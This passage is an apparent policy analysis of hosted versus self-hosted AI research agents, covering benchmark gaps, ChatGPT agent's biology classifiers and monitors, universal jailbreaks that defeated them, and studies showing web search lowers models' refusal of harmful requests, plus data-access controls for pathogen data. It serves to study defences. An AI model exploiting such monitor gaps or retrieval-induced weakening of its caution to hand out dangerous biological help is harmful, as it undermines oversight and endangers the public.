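| ClimbMix web pages | 553 million | 68.4% | 35.1% | 45.6% |

GPT-5.4 led the better open-weight model by 8 points on the smallest collection, 17 on Wikipedia and 23 on ClimbMix. The size of the ClimbMix lead is uncertain because that test has only 57 questions, of which GPT-5.4 answered 39 and Tongyi DeepResearch 26. The questions also differ between collections, but the pattern suggests that tests on small collections understate the advantage of hosted models on the open web, at least over open-weight models of this size.

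The number of searches may be part of the reason. On Wikipedia, GPT-5.4 made about 42 searches per question and Qwen3.8-27B about 14. But Tongyi DeepResearch made 35 and scored lower than Qwen, so searching more is not enough if the queries are poor.

The software around the model also affected scores. With the same search index, Tongyi DeepResearch scored 65.7% on BrowseComp-Plus in its original software and 80.1% in CORE, while GPT-5.4 rose from 84.7% to 94.9%. A self-hosted user can improve the software in this way without retraining the model. Without any tools, Tongyi DeepResearch scored 4.6%, so nearly all of its success came from searching.

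### Hosted and bought search with the same model

OpenRouter's results come closest to the comparison that matters for self-hosted users. In August 2026, it tested several models on the live web with search from Exa, Perplexity and Parallel. It also tested GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's search tool for developers. The scores below are for runs of up to 25 turns.

| Search service | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
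|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 89.0% | 82.4% | 77.0% |
| Parallel | 86.3% | 77.9% | 69.1% |
| Exa | 82.2% | 77.8% | 67.4% |
| OpenAI's own search | Not tested | 77.8% | Not tested |

Take GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's search as the hosted system, and DeepSeek V4 Flash with Perplexity's as the self-hosted one. The gap is 0.8 points:

77.8 − 77.0 = (77.8 − 82.4) + (82.4 − 77.0) = −4.6 + 5.4

On these figures, OpenAI's search had no advantage over Perplexity's or Exa's. The hosted model added 5.4 points, but using OpenAI's search instead of Perplexity's lowered the score by 4.6. If the self-hosted user buys search from Exa instead, the gap is 10.4 points, all of it due to the model.

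The samples are too small to rule out a modest advantage for OpenAI's search. The run with OpenAI's search covered 99 questions, which gives a margin of error of about 8 points either way, and DeepSeek's run with Perplexity covered 100. OpenRouter gave the models only excerpts from search results, whereas a hosted product such as ChatGPT can open the pages. OpenRouter did not run DeepSeek with OpenAI's search, so the reverse calculation isn't possible.

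A second comparison supports the same conclusion. Claude Opus 5 scored 89.0% with Perplexity's excerpts alone, 1.8 points below the 90.8% that Anthropic reported with page fetching, code execution and a much larger budget. One of the best hosted models therefore achieved most of its reported performance with a purchased search service.

DeepSeek V4 Flash seems to have gained more from better search than the stronger models did. In OpenRouter's tests, switching from Exa to Perplexity added 9.6 points to its score, compared with 6.8 for Claude Opus 5 and 4.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It cost about 8 cents per question with Perplexity, while GPT-5.6 Sol cost 68 cents with OpenAI's search. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) lists DeepSeek V4 Flash as an open-weight model with 284 billion parameters. OpenRouter tested a version labeled 0731, so these scores apply to self-hosted users only if that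 version can be downloaded or performs much like the downloadable one.

### Open search agents

Some developers release models trained specifically for research. Alibaba released Tongyi DeepResearch in 2025. It has about 30 billion parameters but uses only 3.3 billion for each token, so it takes relatively little compute to run. Its developers trained it on artificial research tasks and published both the model and its software. DR Tulu, released the same year by the Allen Institute for AI, writes long reports with citations, a skill that BrowseComp does not measure.

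Later projects released more of what is needed to train such a model. OpenResearcher published a method for generating practice searches from a stored collection, without paying for live search, and OpenSeeker released its full training data. However, OpenResearcher's model scored lower than the older Tongyi DeepResearch when Vuong and colleagues ran both in CORE, with 62.4% on BrowseComp-Plus compared with 80.1%.

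General-purpose models have also gained much of this skill. One of them, Qwen3.8-27B, beat Tongyi DeepResearch on two of the three collections. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence then trained Qwen3.8-27B further to make AREX-2, and released the model and its software. AREX-2 scored 84.0% on BrowseComp, close to GPT-5.5's 84.4% from April 2026. AREX-2 could take up to 1,500 turns on a question, so a small model may be making up for weaker judgment by searching a great deal.

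Training has much less effect when the starting model is weak. In *CAFE* (2026), several stages of search training raised an older-generation, 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's share of exactly correct answers on BrowseComp-Plus only from 4.4% to 7.7%.

### The comparison in biology

The tests above all use harmless trivia. The most direct comparison in a field relevant to misuse comes from the gpt-oss study, for which SecureBio ran four biology tests in 2025, on practical virology, molecular biology, human pathogens and rare expert knowledge. It tested DeepSeek R1, then one of the strongest open-weight models, with and without browsing.

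The worst-case version of gpt-oss scored about 3 to 5 points higher on average than DeepSeek R1 with browsing, and roughly matched a version of o3 that did not refuse harmful requests. So an existing open-weight model with browsing was within a few points of a leading hosted model.

DeepSeek R1 had received none of the extra training that gpt-oss had, so the 3 to 5 point gap does not measure search skill. With the same training, DeepSeek R1 might have closed the gap or moved ahead. Two other open-weight models, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, came out too late for SecureBio's tests.

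OpenAI included both of those models in its biology tests. On most of the tests, at least one existing open-weight model scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss without browsing. The exception was TroubleshootingBench, which is based on unpublished laboratory procedures, where gpt-oss was clearly ahead even before the extra training.

Hosted models have since improved, as SecureBio's 2026 results for GPT-5.5 showed, so matching o3 no longer means matching the best hosted models. No known study has repeated the comparison with 2026 open-weight models and given all the models the same search tools and training.

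### How far behind are open-weight models now?

How far open-weight models lag behind hosted ones depends on the skill. On BrowseComp, Kimi K3 scored higher in July 2026 than any single hosted agent then on Steel.dev's list. DeepSeek V4 Pro's April score was about two months behind, since Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had already passed it in February. The much smaller AREX-2 was about seven months behind the same Gemini model. The real lags may be longer, because the best scores are bunched just above 90%, which leaves little room for a stronger model to score much higher.

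Government tests of hacking show a larger gap. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, published on July 23, 2026, found that Kimi K3 performed significantly below the leading hosted models. On ExploitBench's 41 tasks, it never achieved the most serious kind of attack, which lets an attacker run any code on the target, while the leading models did so on about half. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest US models, and it completed the attack once in ten attempts. Moonshot later released the model's weights, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

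Kimi K3 can therefore be nearly as good as hosted models at searching but well behind them at hacking. Part of this contrast may come from who ran the tests, since Moonshot reported its own BrowseComp score. But the contrast also fits the earlier evidence that hacking depends mostly on the model's skill, which better search can't provide.

Kimi K3 did better in both hacking tests than GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI (2026) judged GLM-5.2 similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, a hosted model released six months earlier. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI gives the lag of 4 to 7 months mentioned earlier for hacking alone, and warns against applying it to other abilities.

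Hardware is another limit. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about a hundred times as many as AREX-2, and Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 specialized AI chips. If each chip cost $3 an hour to rent, 64 would cost $192 an hour, far more than the search itself. A well-funded group could afford this for a short project, but an individual is more likely to use a smaller model. For most self-hosted users, the gap that matters is therefore between hosted products and models such as AREX-2 or Qwen3.8-27B.

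## What operators of hosted search can see and block

Self-hosting gives users more privacy, even if their search is only as good as a hosted product's. A company that runs both the model and its search can link a user's request to the resulting searches and answer. It can then withhold the answer or close the account. Much of that control disappears when people run the model themselves.

| Set-up | Who sees the request | Who sees the searches | Who sees the answer |
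|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted product | Its developer | Its developer and any outside search supplier | Its developer |
| Self-hosted model with a search API | Only the user | The search company | Only the user |
| Self-hosted model with a local collection | Only the user | Only the user | Only the user |

### Controls on a hosted product

When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it said it had trained the model to refuse all requests for help with biological weapons and to avoid detailed, practical answers on dual-use biology. It said it also blocked the agent from opening certain websites associated with harmful or illegal activity.

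Two automated monitors checked all the agent's traffic, including its final answers. A fast classifier looked for material related to biology and passed what it found to a slower reasoning model, which decided whether the user could safely see the response. In OpenAI's tests, the classifier caught 96% of biology-related material. The reasoning model caught about 84% of the dangerous material in a deliberately difficult set of examples. About a third of what it flagged was acceptable, so the system would have blocked some legitimate researchers' answers.

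If those rates applied to real use and the errors were independent, the monitors together would catch 0.96 × 0.84, or about 80%, of dangerous responses. Someone who made three dangerous requests would have a 0.2³, or 0.8%, chance of getting past the monitors every time. But the errors are probably not independent, because a method that gets past the monitors once may work again. OpenAI therefore focused on "universal jailbreaks", which defeat the safeguards across many requests. The UK's AISI found seven that worked on early versions of the product, and OpenAI says it fixed them all.

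A hosted provider can also look for patterns across many conversations. OpenAI expected that anyone trying to cause severe biological harm would have to question the model repeatedly over weeks or months. Automated systems and human experts reviewed conversations, and OpenAI could ban users or, in extreme cases, notify the police. OpenAI tested this process on two days of activity by its own expert testers. The process flagged every active tester, and staff banned their accounts. But the testers were trying hard to obtain dangerous material, so they were probably easier to spot than someone asking a few ordinary-looking questions.

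OpenAI also tested how much ChatGPT agent helped novices with its safeguards on. Participants took two one-hour quizzes on biological threats, one with search engines but no language model and the other with the agent available. On one topic, the average score was 44.7% without the agent and 50.5% with it. On the other, it was 37.8% without the agent and 36.9% with it. The test could detect only a large effect, and none appeared. No group used the agent without safeguards, so the test can't show whether the safeguards prevented a large effect.

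Hosted safeguards can change after release. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* tested 52 models on 542 expert-written questions. SecureBio thought models should refuse 398 risky questions when a member of the public asked them and answer the other 144. Refusal rates on the risky questions ranged from under 10% to almost 100%, and every open-weight model refused fewer than half.

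Over three months, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came to refuse almost 30% more risky questions after Google added a layer of refusals outside the model, and it answered as many harmless questions as before. GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 became less cautious over the same period.

SecureBio estimates that closed models are only about four months ahead of open-weight ones in capability. It argues that even the best hosted safeguards provide little practical security if people can freely download a capable model that rarely refuses.

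### How search can weaken a model's caution

Adding search can also make a hosted model less likely to refuse. In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and four open-weight models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. They gave each model harmful requests under three conditions: no retrieval, Wikipedia retrieval and web search. For comparison, they tested versions of the open-weight models that others had altered to remove refusals.

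The table shows the share of requests that each model refused in one of the study's two sets of harmful requests.

| Model | No retrieval | Wikipedia | Web search | Web search with safety instructions | Altered model, no retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 90% | 62% | 67% | 65% | 10% |
| LLaMA3.2-3B | 82% | 65% | 62% | 79% | 58% |
| Gemma3-4B | 88% | 63% | 61% | 79% | 24% |
| Mistral0.3-7B | 86% | 57% | 57% | 55% | 46% |
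| GPT-4o-mini | 75% | 68% | 57% | 73% | Not available |

Web search lowered the average refusal rate from 84% to 61%. Safety scores for the answers also fell by 0.5 to 1.1 points on a five-point scale. The margins of error on the individual refusal rates are about 5 to 12 points, but all five models refused less with search, and the same happened with the other set of requests.

Safety instructions brought LLaMA and GPT-4o-mini almost back to their original levels in the table but did nothing for Qwen or Mistral. Yu and colleagues write more broadly that such instructions fail to prevent the problem. They also write that models with retrieval are often less safe than altered models without it. That was true in some of their tests for social bias, but on the harmful requests in the table, every model with search still refused more often than its altered version.

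Dangerous information in the search results does not seem to be the cause. In a separate experiment with LLaMA, a single retrieved document produced most of the change, and retrieving more documents or more accurate ones made little further difference. Yu and colleagues suggest that a model with a search tool may treat a request as a task of gathering and summarizing information, and give less weight to whether it should help.

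In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) matched 1,405 real web pages to 320 harmful requests and tested eight open-weight models. Even pages that warned against the harmful behavior increased harmful compliance by an average of 25% compared with no retrieval. The effect was strongest when the page was closely related to the request. They found that the harmful content in the answers came from the models, not the pages.

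Search can make a model more harmful without retrieving anything dangerous, by making it more likely to share information it learned in training. This may account for some of the harm that appears when search is switched on. It also limits the value of blocking dangerous websites, because a page from a safety organization can have a similar effect.

Agents that do longer research may add to the problem. *Security of Deep Research Agents*, a review by Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), cites a study in which research agents produced harmful reports that were better structured and easier to act on than answers from ordinary chat.

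Most of the models in these two experiments were small, and none had the full set of monitors that a hosted product can use. However, Nawal and colleagues saw similar patterns in several leading closed models, and harmful compliance stayed high when they added an input and output filter to the models they tested. These findings weaken the case that hosted search is safer, but they matter less for a self-hosted user who has already removed the model's refusals.

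### What a search company can see

Luo and colleagues point out that a search company receives every query an agent sends it. It usually doesn't see the user's original request or the model's answer. A query about how a virus survives outside the body could come from a hospital, a student or someone planning an attack, and the search company has little information to distinguish them. A long series of queries might reveal more, but only if the company stores and analyzes them.

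Brave's *Search API Terms of Use* (2026) takes effect when a customer clicks to accept or uses the service. Clicking doesn't establish who the customer is. According to its *Privacy Policy*, Brave keeps queries for at most 90 days, for billing and troubleshooting, and collects nothing that links a query to an individual or device. In its data processing agreement, Brave says it cannot identify the person a query relates to.

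Those statements fit a business that sends Brave queries on behalf of its own users. If a self-hosted user holds the account, the billing record might still connect the queries to it. But Brave also advertises an option to have no queries retained, which it recommends for sensitive medical, financial and legal work. This option protects legitimate customers but also leaves investigators less evidence.

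Tavily's *Acceptable Use Policy* prohibits uses that promote or enable hacking, malware, phishing or "weapons-related wrongdoing". Exa's *Privacy Policy* sets no fixed retention period for personal information, allowing Exa to keep it for as long as "reasonably necessary". It is unclear whether Brave, Tavily or Exa screens queries for dangerous content.

Under Microsoft's *Terms of Use for Grounding with Bing Search*, Bing's results come through approved Microsoft products. So when Microsoft runs both the model and the search, it can see much of what the developer of a hosted product sees.

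Only the user sees searches of a local collection. The operators of the archive that supplied the documents may know that someone downloaded millions of papers, but not which ones the user later read.

### Would duties on search companies help?

Governments could require companies that sell search APIs to check customers' identities, keep records or screen queries. Screening would be difficult because dangerous queries are rare and often look like ordinary research. Suppose one biology query in 100,000 comes from someone planning harm, and a screen catches 84% of these, the share OpenAI's reasoning model caught in its test, while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. Out of 10 million queries, the screen would catch 84 of the 100 dangerous ones and wrongly flag about 100,000 others.

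Most of those false alarms would involve scientists and students. In practice, a search company's screen might do worse than this, because it would have only the query, while OpenAI's monitors could also examine the user's request and the model's answer.

Identity checks and record-keeping would cause fewer wrongful refusals. They could help the police trace someone after a crime and might deter some people. But researchers would lose some privacy, especially those working in medicine or on unpublished projects, and a duty to keep records would conflict with the promise some services make to store nothing.

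None of these duties would affect a local collection that someone has already downloaded. A person could also switch to a provider in another country or type the searches into an ordinary search engine. The duties would be more useful for investigating misuse than for preventing it.

### Reserving sensitive sources for vetted users

Operators can also let anyone use a hosted model but give only vetted users access to hazardous material, as with the database for trusted users that O'Brien and colleagues suggested. OpenAI said in 2025 that it was building a similar program around a less restricted version of ChatGPT agent. Approved customers in fields such as biodefense would get detailed answers on dual-use topics, but the model would still refuse to help with weapons.

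SecureBio's test includes 149 questions that SecureBio thinks models should refuse for the general public but answer for verified researchers. This benefits those researchers because a company can answer them without answering everyone.

The approval requirement burdens people who struggle to get approved. OpenAI said it would consider applicants' biosafety and security controls as well as their intended use. A large laboratory can document these more easily than a student, an independent scientist or a small team in a country with few recognized institutions.

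An operator can keep control of a private database if users receive only answers, not the underlying files. Even then, an approved user could pass answers on, and OpenAI acknowledged that the safety of its program depends partly on participants' own security. If the same documents are already public, someone running a self-hosted model can download them without being vetted.

NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes similar tiers for specialized AI tools for biology, with guidance on who counts as a legitimate user and how to verify them. The tiers would have the same weakness for any downloadable tool, because a developer cannot check who uses a copy.

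### Keeping new pathogen data off the open web

Some researchers want to restrict the most dangerous data before anyone publishes it. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five levels of access.

| Level | Kind of data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly all biological data | Open |
| 1 | General genetic and structural data on viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with records of use |
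| 2 | Data on traits of animal viruses, such as the ability to jump between species | Verified identity |
| 3 | Data on how viruses that infect people spread, cause disease or evade immunity | Approval of the planned use |
| 4 | Data on changes that make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous | Screening of users in advance |

For levels 3 and 4, researchers would work in a secure environment. They would bring their programs to the data and take away only results that had passed a check.

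The main purpose is to control what people can use to train specialized biological models. The developers of Evo 2, one such model, left out the genomes of viruses that infect complex organisms, and it then performed poorly on tasks involving human viruses. When some of Bloomfield's co-authors trained it further on human viruses, its predictions improved. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) says more generally that outsiders can use public data to restore what a careful developer left out.

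The proposal would also affect search. If researchers never post a dataset on the open web, neither a hosted search agent nor a self-hosted one can find it there. Unlike monitoring by a hosted provider, this protection doesn't depend on which model a person uses.

Legitimate researchers would face delays and extra work. Bloomfield and colleagues note that committees controlling access to human genetic data at the US National Institutes of Health can take months to decide, and scientists have little chance to appeal. They therefore want guaranteed deadlines, independent appeals and public funding for the secure environments, which small laboratories could not afford to build. In a memo, the engineering biology consortium EBRC (2026) also calls for managed access run by the US government, partly to make scattered biological data easier for researchers to use.

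Delays would matter most in an outbreak. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions on data about a pathogen causing a significant outbreak, but officials might not recognize such an outbreak in time. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post sympathetic to the proposal, notes that scientists shared the first genome of the virus on January 10, 2020. Vaccine developers were using it before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. A panel would have had to lift the restrictions before anyone knew how serious the outbreak was.

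Experts also disagree about whether narrow restrictions can work. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), an article in *Science*, supports regularly reviewed limits on a small set of pathogen data. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) argues that nobody can identify in advance the data points that enable dangerous predictions without also losing useful ones, and that the main option is to leave out large amounts of data. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that their levels rest on an untested assumption about which data matter most, and that they would have to revise the levels if models could learn the same things from ordinary genetic sequences.

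Bloomfield and colleagues propose governance rules that cover only newly created data, since nobody can withdraw what is already on the web. New data would stay protected only until someone leaked it or a country without similar rules published equivalent data. They suggest hidden markers that could trace a leak to its source, but these are still hard to preserve when someone edits the data, and they wouldn't remove the leaked copies.
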